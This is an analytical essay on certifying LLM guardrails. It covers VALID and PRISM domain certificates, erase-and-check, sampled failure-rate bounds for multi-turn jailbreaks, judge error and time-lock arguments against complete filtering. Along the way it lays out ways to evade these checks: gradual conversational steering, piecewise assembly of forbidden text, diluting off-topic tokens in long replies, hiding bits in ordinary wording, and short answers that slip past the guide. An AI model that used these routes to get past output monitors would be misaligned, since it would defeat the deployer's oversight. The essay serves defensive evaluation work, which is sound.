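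A good answer to a permitted question should be fairly probable under both models, so the ratio stays small. An off-topic answer may be probable under the main model but very improbable under the guide, which makes the ratio large. With *k* = 5, the main model's probability may be up to 2⁵ = 32 times the guide's per token on average.

The bound follows from step 3. Rearranging the inequality shows that any reply that passes must satisfy

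*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*)

For the system to send *y* on a particular attempt, it must have rejected every earlier reply, and the main model must then write *y*. The probability of the earlier rejections is at most 1, so the probability of sending *y* on that attempt is at most *L*(*y* | *x*), and therefore at most 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*). If *y* doesn't pass the check, the probability is zero. Adding up the *T* attempts gives the bound for the whole system, *M*:

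*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound.

The limit on attempts matters because it caps how much the bound can weaken. VALID adapts a rule from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) that was meant to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works. Under the original rule, the system keeps trying until a reply passes, and the bound must be divided by the share of replies that pass. If only one reply in 1,000 passes, the bound becomes 1,000 times weaker, and a user might find prompts for which even fewer pass. With *T* = 5, VALID's bound is at most five times weaker than with one attempt.

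VALID checks the complete text of a reply, so the system can't show customers the reply while the model is still writing it. The deployer also needs the token probabilities that the main model actually uses to generate the reply.

Here are the bounds for a 20-token text with *k* = 5 and *T* = 1, which makes 2^(*kN*) about 1.3 × 10³⁰:

| Guide's probability per token | *G*(*y*) | Bound |
|---|---|---|
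| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.03 | 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | 12,000 |

No probability can exceed 1, so the last bound restricts nothing. Each extra token shrinks the bound when the probability per token is below 1/32, or about 0.031, and raises it when the probability is above that. A useless bound is harmless for a permitted answer, but it is a problem for off-topic text that happens to be plausible under the guide.

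### Why a tiny bound on each text is not enough

Suppose there are 10³⁰ off-topic texts like the one in the first row of the table. Their bounds add up to 1.3, so together they don't limit the chance of going off topic. A writer with about 32 reasonable choices for each of just 20 tokens could produce that many texts.

The sum is a crude estimate, and the assistant could also go off topic every time without violating any of its atomic certificates. If the main model spread its replies evenly over those 10³⁰ texts, it would write each one with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is below the limit of 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰, so every one would pass the check. Real models usually concentrate on far fewer wordings, which makes their off-topic replies easier for VALID to catch, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

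Emde and colleagues recognise that they can't calculate the sum over all forbidden texts, so they use the largest bound on any single text instead. But they informally define the guarantee as a limit on the total probability of all outputs outside the permitted domain.

One of their examples has the same problem. They imagine a deployer who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one reply a year from the forbidden collection, and they recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹. Ten requests a second is about 3 × 10⁸ a year, so that limit is about right if the collection contains one text. If it contains 1,000 texts that each just meet the limit, the bounds would allow about 300 forbidden replies a year.

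For texts of a given length, VALID's bounds add up to 2^(*kN*) · *T* times the guide's own probability of going off topic. In the example, the guide goes off topic only once in 10³⁰ replies, but the multiplier is also about 10³⁰, so the bounds add up to about 1 and don't limit the total. An acceptance rule with a fixed multiplier, like Vyas and colleagues' rule, would limit it. With a multiplier of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, and *T* = 1, a guide that went off topic once in a million replies would give a system that did so at most about once in a thousand.

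Emde and colleagues let the factor grow with length because a fixed limit can block long permitted replies while allowing short off-topic ones. In their illustration, the main model gives every token a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives 0.05 to tokens in permitted text and 0.01 to tokens in off-topic text. The log-ratio then rises by 1 per token for permitted text and by about 3.3 for off-topic text. A permitted reply of 100 tokens reaches 100 and an off-topic reply of 10 tokens reaches only 33, so no fixed limit could allow the first and block the second. Any threshold *k* between 1 and 3.3 per token separates them, but a per-token threshold no longer bounds the total.

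Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound the total probability of a harmful reply, but only for one fixed prompt. They treat the possible replies as a tree that branches at every token. Calculating the exact probability would mean checking every path, and the number of paths is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the reply's length. They instead search for harmful branches and add up the probabilities of the ones they find. This sum is a lower bound on the true total, even if the search is incomplete.

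A bank could use the same method to prove that its assistant goes off topic at least, say, 2% of the time on a given prompt. That lower bound could be enough to reject a model, but not to approve one. To prove in this way that the probability of an off-topic reply is at most 0.001%, the bank would have to find on-topic replies that together make up 99.999% of the total probability. Estimating the off-topic probability from random samples is more practical, but it gives a statistical estimate with a confidence level instead of a proof.

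### What the certificate costs a medical assistant

In their most realistic test, Emde and colleagues used a medical assistant based on Llama-3-8B. Its guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection on medical research, and then on some of Llama's own answers. The off-topic texts were general-knowledge answers from SQuAD, with medical subjects removed.

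At a threshold where VALID wrongly refused 10% of permitted replies, 95% of the off-topic texts had atomic bounds below 10⁻¹⁰. The domain certificate was much weaker because it depends on the text with the highest bound. Lowering it to 10⁻⁵ meant wrongly refusing 15% of permitted replies.

Most of that drop in performance comes from the certificate, not from detecting off-topic text. With the threshold that worked best for detection alone, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic texts and only 1% of permitted ones. A bank that cared only about its observed error rates would choose that threshold and accept a weaker bound.

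Emde and colleagues also measured how many medical questions the certified system could still answer. A question counted only if Llama chose the correct option and VALID accepted the full-length reference answer.

| Domain certificate | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues state that the 10⁻¹⁰ certificate applies to a finite set of off-topic replies. Their test also left out some of the hardest cases, because they removed SQuAD answers that could equally well be medical, such as "10 million people every year", and concentrated on replies of at least ten tokens. Short replies tend to have the weakest bounds. At a guide probability of 0.01 per token, the bound in the example above is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 20 tokens but 0.003 for five.

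The results were much worse on medical exam questions from MMLU. The certified system scored 37.1% with a domain certificate of 1, which restricts nothing, and 14.1% with a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to the guide's training on PubMedQA, which many MMLU answers did not resemble. A bank's guide trained on product leaflets might likewise reject correct answers written in a more conversational style.

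Allowing more attempts reduces false refusals, and even ten attempts weaken the bound by only one order of magnitude. In the medical test, five attempts roughly halved the false refusal rate for thresholds above 2. But if every permitted question had an independent 15% chance of rejection on each attempt, five attempts would reduce the rate to less than 0.01%. The guide must therefore reject nearly every answer the main model writes to many of the refused questions.

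### Starting from a guide that already knows the language

A guide trained from scratch learns both its subject and its language from one narrow collection of text. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, start instead from Llama-3.2-1B, a small general-purpose model. Without further training, it caught only 9% of off-topic replies because it assigns high probability to most fluent text, whatever the subject.

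Their method, PRISM, therefore trains the guide on 20,000 medical replies and 20,000 replies on other subjects. They compared four ways of doing this:

- Gradient ascent (GA) raises the probability of medical replies and lowers the probability of the others.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has the same aim but discourages the guide from moving too far from a reference model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the guide pairs of replies and trains it to prefer the medical one.
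- Binary classification (BC) turns the guide into a classifier that gives each reply a single score for how medical it is.

The table compares them with VALID's original guide. The middle columns use replies written by Llama-3-8B, and the last two give PubMedQA scores at two levels of certification. Without a certificate, the model scored 72.5%.

| Guide | Off-topic replies caught | Permitted replies refused | Score at 10⁻⁵ | Score at 10⁻¹⁰ |
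|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | 90.5% | 9.4% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM, GA | 97.6% | 3.1% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM, NPO | 92.3% | 3.3% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| PRISM, DPO | 95.0% | 5.8% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| PRISM, BC | 98.5% | 8.6% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Binary classification did best on the certified benchmark, and its score barely fell even at 10⁻¹⁰. But it rejected 8.6% of the permitted replies that Llama wrote, compared with 0.1% of the reference replies in the collection. If the benchmark checks reference answers, as Emde and colleagues' version does, the 72.4% probably overstates how often real users would get an answer.

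VALID's scores are far below the 66.7% and 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported for the same kind of guide, probably because PRISM's off-topic collection is broader, with replies from ChatGPT and a larger Llama model as well as SQuAD. Because the worst text determines a domain certificate, adding a single text to which the guide assigns a high probability can ruin it. A bank should therefore ask which off-topic texts a certificate covers before comparing it with another.

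On a separate collection of real chatbot conversations, VALID would have had to refuse more than half of permitted replies to get any meaningful certificate. Only the GA and BC guides could get one while refusing fewer than 20% of them.

Zhang and colleagues also disguised 100 maths problems as medical stories and describe VALID as easily tricked by them. But its low F1 score of 0.48 was mostly due to false refusals. It detected 86 of the 100 problems and wrongly refused 17% of permitted replies. The BC guide caught every problem and refused no permitted replies, which suggests that a pretrained guide is much better at recognising a text's subject when the vocabulary comes from a different one.

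### When the guide's score is not a probability

The BC guide produces a score instead of the probability of a text, so it isn't obvious that VALID's theorem still applies. The algebra does. The derivation uses only the acceptance rule, and it works if we replace *G*(*y*) with any positive number *s*(*y*) that doesn't depend on the prompt:

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *s*(*y*)

But a bound of this kind can be very small without meaning much. A yes-or-no filter could give on-topic text a score of 1 and off-topic text a score of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For a 20-token text that the filter labels off-topic, the bound in the earlier example would be about 10⁻⁹⁷⁰. If the developer changed the lower score to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, the bound would shrink by another thousand orders of magnitude, though the filter would make the same decisions. The bound establishes only that the system almost never sends text that its own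 filter has labelled off-topic. If the filter mislabels an essay about the First World War as banking, the bound for that essay is useless.

A real probability also gives a useless bound when the guide is wrong, but only for a limited number of texts. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/*p* texts can have a probability of *p* or higher. With *N* = 20, *k* = 5 and *T* = 1, no more than about 10³⁵ texts can have a bound above 10⁻⁵. One of the tokenisers in Emde and colleagues' experiments has 256,000 tokens, which can form about 10¹⁰⁸ sequences of 20 tokens. The theorem therefore gives a bound of 10⁻⁵ or lower for all but a tiny fraction of them. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because most of those sequences are gibberish, but a classifier has no such limit and can give a high score to any number of texts.

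The BC guide may still be the best choice for a bank because it caught the most off-topic replies in tests. The exponent in its certificate adds little to those results, as is true of very large exponents in general. For example, the GA guide made the median off-topic reference reply nearly 15,000 orders of magnitude less probable than under the main model alone. Somebody accidentally switching off the check, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers, is vastly more likely than an event with that probability.

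### Why steering doesn't raise the bound

In a conversation, the prompt *x* is everything the main model reads, including all the earlier turns. With *h*ₜ₋₁ for the history, *u*ₜ for the user's new message and *r*ₜ for the reply, the theorem becomes

*M*(*r*ₜ | *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*r*ₜ)

The right-hand side of the bound does not depend on the conversation history. If a student spends 50 turns moving from savings accounts to the First World War, the bound for any particular paragraph about the war is the same as it was at the start. This holds whether the steering works through accumulation or through a well-organised sequence of steps.

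Steering can make VALID more likely to reject an off-topic reply, because steering normally works by making the reply more probable under the main model, and VALID discards replies that are far more probable under the main model than under the guide. Suppose the guide gives a 20-token sentence from the student's essay a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, so that the sentence passes only if the main model's probability is below 1.3 × 10⁻³⁰. If the student asks for the essay without any preparation, the main model might write that sentence with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. The sentence would pass the check but would practically never appear. After four turns of preparation, the probability might be 10⁻¹⁰, and VALID would discard the sentence.

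Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a particular text therefore has to make it as probable as possible without exceeding a limit, and probably can't see the guide's probabilities. For example, telling the main model to repeat a sentence makes it very likely to write that sentence, so the sentence gets rejected. However well the attacker does, the bound for that text still holds.

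This is an advantage over classifiers, which gradual steering can get past whether they read only the latest message or the whole history. Steering doesn't affect the guide if the reply states its subject explicitly, because an essay on the war is equally unlike banking text whatever conversation came before it.

### What a user can still gain from many turns

If the probability of a given text is at most *ε* on each turn, the probability that the user gets it at least once in *n* turns is at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, or roughly *nε* when *nε* is small. This holds even if the user chooses each message after reading the last reply, because the bound on each turn applies after any conversation history.

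| Turns | Upper limit on getting one given text, at *ε* = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02% |
| 2,000 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 63% |

For any one text, these limits are reassuring except against the most persistent users. But a student who wants an essay would accept any of an enormous number of them, so we have to multiply the limit by that number too.

A user can also collect a text in pieces. Suppose the bound on a model's chance of producing a 100-token text is 10⁻¹⁰ in a single reply, but 0.1 for each piece when the text is split across ten short replies. The chance of getting all ten pieces right the first time is still at most 10⁻¹⁰. But a user who keeps each correct piece and asks again only for the missing ones might need about ten tries per piece, so the bounds don't rule out getting the whole text in around 100 tries.

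Cohen (2025) proves a result of this kind in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* for near access-freeness, the copyright guarantee that Vyas and colleagues proposed. The guarantee requires a model to produce any text at most 2^*k* times as often as a "safe" model that was not trained on the copyrighted work. If the safe model outputs three bits at random, they match the work one time in eight. With *k* = 3, the real model may be eight times as likely to output those bits, so it can get them right every time. Cohen shows that a fixed series of prompts can recover the training data *k* bits at a time, even though each reply stays within the limit.

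VALID's factor is much larger. With *k* = 5, a 20-token reply could in theory carry up to 100 bits of hidden information, about 12 characters of plain text, in wording to which the guide assigns an ordinary probability. The model would have to use a code, so this is more a limit on what the theorem guarantees than a likely way to get homework done.

Pieces that are on topic are a more realistic problem. A student could ask the bank's assistant what inflation is, how it affects savers, why interest rates rise and who benefits when they do. A bank might want its assistant to answer all four questions, and the answers together would make a decent economics essay. None of the answers is a forbidden text, so no certificate applies to them, and a better guide wouldn't help.

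Off-topic text can also go undetected inside a single long reply, because VALID compares the average log-ratio per token with *k*. In Emde and colleagues' illustration, permitted text averages 1 and off-topic text about 3.3, so a threshold of *k* = 2 separates them. But a reply with 80 permitted tokens and 20 off-topic ones averages about 1.5 and passes. The same dilution weakened detectors that average over turns. The atomic bound on the probability of that exact reply is around 10⁻⁸⁴, but VALID would still accept the reply whenever the model wrote it.

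### The cost of ignoring the conversation

The guide doesn't take the question as input, so the probability it gives a reply can't reflect whether the reply answers the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax assistant that replies "Once a year." The guide gives this reply the same probability whether the user asked "How often is a tax report due?", for which it is a good answer, or "How often should I shower?", for which it is a terrible one.

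Short answers make this worse. If a bank's guide gives "Yes" a probability of 0.1, the bound with *k* = 5 and *T* = 1 is 3.2, which restricts nothing. A user could steer the conversation to any topic and then ask yes-or-no questions without the certificate having any effect. The word substitutions that led Cunningham and colleagues to the exchange classifier could cause the same problem, since a reply full of banking terms might be about something else.

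Emde and colleagues suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, as in "You should shower once a year," so that the guide has off-topic text to reject. This should help with accidental drift and simple off-topic questions. It would be less dependable with a determined user, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will keep repeating the subject. PRISM has the same weakness, and Zhang and colleagues leave a certificate that accounts for context to future work.

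Letting the guide read the conversation too, the obvious remedy, would replace *G*(*y*) with *G*(*y* | *x*), so the bound would depend on a prompt that the user controls. A steered conversation could make the off-topic reply likely under the guide as well as under the main model. To keep a guarantee for every prompt, the deployer would have to find the highest probability that the guide could give the reply after any conversation, which is probably as hard as the original problem.

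Under near access-freeness, the safe model used for comparison is given the user's prompt, so the bound changes from one prompt to the next. Cohen proves that, with some training methods, Vyas and colleagues' main algorithm can reproduce a work word for word when the prompt contains only the work's ideas.

A bank could still use both kinds of check. VALID would limit the probability of particular texts under every prompt, and an exchange classifier could catch answers that are off-topic only in context. The proof would hold for the combined system if the classifier could only block replies, because blocking can't make any text more probable. The bank's evidence that the classifier works would still be empirical.

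### Certificates for small changes to a prompt

An alternative is to certify what happens to the user's message instead of the model's reply. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed a method called erase-and-check for attacks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. In its simplest form, it works like this:

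1. Run the filter on the whole message.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, and continue until *d* tokens are gone.
3. Block the message if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If an attacker adds up to *d* tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests must be the original request. The method therefore blocks the disguised message whenever the filter would have blocked the original. Calculating this guarantee doesn't require testing any attacks. If the filter catches 92% of undisguised requests, erase-and-check catches at least 92% of the same requests with any added ending of up to *d* tokens.

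Kumar and colleagues got that 92% with Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, caught all 120 test requests. With *d* = 20, the Llama 2 version correctly allowed 97% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version allowed 98%.

The guarantee is stronger than VALID's in one respect, because the filter stops a recognised request before the model writes anything, so the number of possible replies doesn't matter. But the guarantee holds only for requests that the filter already recognises, with at most *d* tokens added to them, while VALID's bound holds for every prompt.

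Gradual steering rarely fits that description. A five-turn conversation can contain 500 tokens, and an attacker who isn't limited to the end of a message could put extra tokens anywhere. Kumar and colleagues' most general version handles this by deleting every combination of up to *d* tokens. For 500 tokens and *d* = 20, there are about 3 × 10³⁵ ways to delete exactly 20. Even on the short safe prompts in their tests, checking every combination of up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt with the faster filter.

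A steered conversation may not contain a forbidden request that deleting words could expose, so more computing power wouldn't solve the problem. When the student types "now do the same for the other side", deleting words from the message will never produce a request for an essay on the First World War.

The method could also cause more false refusals if a bank used it with a topic classifier. Each shortened version is another chance for a mistake, and a banking question without its last few words may no longer mention banking. Llama 2 wrongly flagged more safe prompts when Kumar and colleagues had it check more versions. DistilBERT was less affected, probably because they had trained it on shortened safe prompts, and a bank would need to do the same.

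## Statistical certificates for conversations

A certificate can also come from sampling. A tester draws conversations at random from a stated distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible conversation, and counts how many fail. The count gives an upper bound on the failure rate for the whole distribution, including conversations the tester never drew.

Suppose the bank samples 300 independent conversations and none fails. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* samples without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

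VALID's bound holds for every prompt but covers only one reply at a time. A sampled bound covers all off-topic replies, whatever their wording, but only for the distribution the tester chose.

### A graph of related questions

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) sampled conversations about 68 harmful goals, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, language models wrote questions about people or books connected to it, and the researchers kept 100. They linked any two questions whose cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions were related but not near-duplicates.

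Each conversation consists of five different questions from this graph. The study compares four ways of choosing them:

- Random node picks questions at random, whether or not they are linked. Each question also has a 20% chance of getting a jailbreak prompt in front of it.
- Graph path follows the links, so each question is related to the one before.
- Graph path with a harmful target does the same, but the last question must be similar to the harmful goal.
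- Adaptive with rejection follows the links and reacts to the model. After an answer, it favours questions at least as close to the harmful goal, and after a refusal, it favours questions further away. A favoured question is 2.5 times as likely as another.

The last two are the most like gradual steering. The path to a harmful target approaches the goal through related questions, but those questions don't depend on the replies, and the path can wander. The adaptive version takes into account only whether the model refused, so unlike Crescendo it can't build on what a reply contained. The steps are also fairly large. A similarity between 0.4 and 0.8 means a turn of 37 to 66 degrees, whereas the student in the bank example never turned more than 25 degrees in one step.

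### Bounds for six models

Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, goal and distribution. GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the harmful information. They then calculated a 95% interval for the failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. These are the median intervals for the cybercrime goals:

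| Model | Random, with jailbreaks | Graph path | Path to harmful target | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% | 0–11% | 0–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 12–37% | 20–47% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 23–51% | 31–60% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 26–55% | 43–72% | 39–68% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 40–69% | 53–80% | 56–83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 47–75% | 54–81% | 54–81% |

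On the chemical and biological goals, Claude's interval was 0–11% under every distribution, while Mistral and DeepSeek reached 55–82% with random questions and jailbreaks. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

Across the six models and two kinds of goal, ending on a harmful question raised the median interval in nine of twelve cases, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. Wang and colleagues write that it "consistently" made the attack more effective. Reacting to refusals as well added little. The table can't show whether related questions work better than unrelated ones, because only the random conversations included jailbreak prompts.

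For one goal, they also varied conversation length from one to nine questions. The bounds generally rose with length for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude, but a failure on any turn counts, so each extra question also adds a chance to fail.

Fifty samples are much more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. Even a perfect score gives an interval of 0–7% for the failure rate, so Nova Premier could hardly have done better, but a bank still couldn't rule out a failure rate of one in twenty. *BEAVER* (2025) offers similar evidence from a larger sample of 300 prompts per task. It found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts in a privacy test were risky for each of five models.

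### Why the study doesn't look for the worst conversation

A set of 100 questions allows about nine billion different sequences of five, too many to test in full. Wang and colleagues also argue that some conversations matter more than others because they are more realistic or more likely to cause harm. Their main reason for measuring a failure rate is that it can distinguish between models, whereas in such a large space a failing conversation probably exists for every model.

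This is a good argument for comparing models. It is less useful to a bank worried about a persistent student, because a conversation that always gets the assistant to write an essay might have a probability of one in nine billion under the test distribution, so it would barely affect the measured rate. If somebody posted that conversation online, it could become one of the most common attacks on the assistant.

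A certificate still gives a bound when real use differs moderately from the test. If no conversation is more than *w* times as common among real users as in the test, the real failure rate is at most *w* times the rate in the test. With a certified bound of 1% and *w* = 10, the real rate could be up to 10%. If a student repeats one conversation known to cause a failure, that conversation becomes so much more common than in the test that *w* is too large for the bound to be useful.

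### Errors by the judge

The interval also treats every verdict by the judge as correct. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. People considered about 45% of the replies harmful. Gao's precision and recall figures imply that a purpose-built classifier labelled 53% of them harmful, and three small general-purpose models 36%, 8% and 3%. A certificate based on the model that labelled only 3% harmful would have been worthless, though Gao didn't tune the instructions, and a larger judge such as GPT-4o may do better.

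Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relationship between the true and measured rates:

measured rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failed conversations that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. With a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 1%, a true failure rate of 1% is measured as 1.96%, and a perfect assistant appears to fail 1% of the time. Missed failures are more dangerous because they make the assistant look safer than it is. If the judge flags only half of the failures, 300 conversations with no flags support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

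Their solution is to estimate both error rates from a small sample labeled by people, and to set a stricter pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. That uncertainty limits how low a failure rate the test can support. With a 1% false positive rate estimated from 1,000 good conversations, their formula can't support a failure rate below about 0.5%, however many more conversations the judge labels.

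The bank should take the human-labelled sample from its own assistant, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's replies were less reliable on replies from other models and defences.

### Changes after the test

A certificate applies to the system that the tester sampled, including its instructions. Adding one section to the system prompt more than doubled Llama 3.3's refusals of plain questions in OffTopicEval. A bad edit could presumably reduce refusals as sharply, so the bank would need a new sample whenever it changed the prompt, the classifier or the model. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until testing ends, although continued monitoring can limit the damage if the monitor can revoke the certificate.

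### Applying the method to a topic restriction

Wang and colleagues certified only harmful answers. What follows applies their method to the bank's assistant and is not a reported result.

The bank would sample whole sessions, because turns within a session depend on one another. Each trial could work like this:

1. Draw an off-topic target at random from a broad collection, such as school essays, programming tasks, recipes and medical questions.
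2. Start with a banking question and move towards the target through linked questions, for a fixed number of turns.
3. Run the session on the complete system, with the real system prompt and classifiers.
4. Count the session as a failure if any reply contains off-topic content.

The judge would need the whole conversation and the bank's rules, since some replies are off-topic only in context. Before sampling, the bank would also have to decide whether borderline cases, such as questions about wartime borrowing, are on-topic.

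Ordinary sessions need a separate certificate. If one session in 10,000 involves steering, a sample of three million real sessions contains only about 300 steered ones. Even if steering never succeeded in the sample, the bank could conclude only that it succeeds less than about 1% of the time.

The table shows how many independent sessions would support a given failure rate with 95% confidence:

| Rate to support | No failures | One failure | Three failures |
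|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 770 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 7.8 million |

Certifying a failure rate below one in a million therefore takes three million sessions without a failure. An assistant whose true failure rate was exactly one in a million would pass this test only 5% of the time. An assistant would need a true rate of about one in 28 million to have a 90% chance of passing.

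The judge's mistakes matter more at this scale. If it wrongly flagged 1% of good sessions, people would have to check 30,000 of them. At two minutes each, that might take 1,000 hours, which is expensive but possible. Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody would review those sessions. If the judge caught only half of all failures, the bank would need six million sessions.

Trying several system prompts also increases the sample size needed. If the bank tests 20 prompts and keeps one that has no failures, that prompt may have passed by luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, address the same problem in choosing instructions for a classifier by dividing the permitted chance of error among the candidates. With 20 candidates, each has to pass at 99.75% confidence, so supporting a failure rate below 1% takes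 about 600 clean conversations instead of 300.

Testers may need fewer samples to estimate how often rare failures occur if they first make those failures common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations to create an unsafe version and sampled replies from it. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so a reply 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

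The method needs access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues used it on individual prompts, not steered conversations. It can also underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test to up to 1,000 times more queries. Its forecasts were often useful, but they aren't certificates because they depend on a trend continuing.

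The bank probably doesn't need a rate of one in a million. If 100 students a day tried to steer its assistant, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean one off-topic session every ten days. About 3,000 clean sessions would be enough to support that rate.

### Certificates for attackers who adapt

The statistics remain valid when an attacker reacts to each reply, as long as the conversations are independent of one another. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) used this design to test AI agents that choose software tools in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*. In each of a trial's ten rounds, a language model wrote misleading tool descriptions after seeing the agent's previous choice. The rounds within a trial depended on one another, but the 1,000 trials were independent because each started afresh. In the two hardest tests, the agents chose acceptable tools in every round in at most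 about 20% of trials, with 95% confidence.

A bank could similarly have a language model play the student. The certificate would then cover only that simulated student, and a cleverer one might succeed more often.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) aim to bound the worst case. They define robustness as the lowest probability, over all permitted attackers, that a model stays safe for *k* turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least *p*, whatever happened before, then all *k* turns are safe with probability at least *p*ᵏ. At 95% per turn, the bound falls to 36% after 20 turns.

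Dividing conversations into regions of similar content, and treating turns that stay in a region separately from those that cross into another, improves the bound. In one example, 17 turns within regions are each 98% safe and three crossings are each 70% safe, which gives 0.98¹⁷ × 0.70³, or about 24%. Using 90% for all 20 turns would give about 12%.

For GPT-4o, the certified probability of staying safe was 55% over five turns and 32% over ten. In Crescendo-style tests, the model stayed safe in 78% and 62% of conversations, respectively. But the permitted attackers can change only a few characters in a reference message, so the guarantee doesn't cover Crescendo or any other gradual steering. Liu and colleagues also found the regions by grouping safe conversations, and they acknowledge that attackers may go outside those regions.

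Conf-Guard, the detector that adds a measure of unusual replies to existing classifiers, comes closer to what a bank would want. Zhang and colleagues use a calibration set of *n* attack conversations, each labeled where it first succeeded. To guarantee that the detector stops a share *γ* of new attacks in time, they set its threshold so that it stops at least (*n* + 1)*γ* of the calibration attacks in time. With 60 attacks and a target of 95%, it has to stop at least 58.

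The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but with fewer than 19 attacks, the only threshold that meets a 95% target ends every conversation. To guarantee missing no more than one attack in a million, the bank would need at least 999,999 calibration attacks. The guarantee also does not limit false refusals.

The guarantee allows attackers to adapt freely within a conversation, as long as the calibration and future conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This is true, for example, when they all come from randomly chosen members of the same pool of attackers. Zhang and colleagues found no violations of the guarantee in their main tests. When they calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, it held in most but not all cases.

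The bank could hire students at random from a large pool and pay them to try to get an essay from the assistant. The guarantee would then cover other students from that pool making the same kind of attempt, however cleverly they adapted to the assistant's replies. It wouldn't cover a student who had read someone else's successful conversation, or a student's fifth attempt if the hired students had each made only one.

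## Proofs that filtering cannot be complete

Three theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that a better filter could bring a bank's certified failure rate of one in 1,000 down to zero. One proves that some models accept harmful requests that no filter using less compute than the model can recognise. Another argues that a filter can't reliably judge what a text means, and the third proves that long prompts can draw rare behaviour out of an unfiltered model. Each proof depends on assumptions that a bank's assistant may not meet.

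### Requests that a cheaper filter can't recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that screens prompts for a model with much more computing power than the filter has. They assume that there are very many harmless prompts and that the filter must accept nearly all of them, since otherwise it could succeed by refusing everything.

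They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle hides a message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. The best-known kind starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and after each squaring keeps only the remainder on division by *n*:

solution = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

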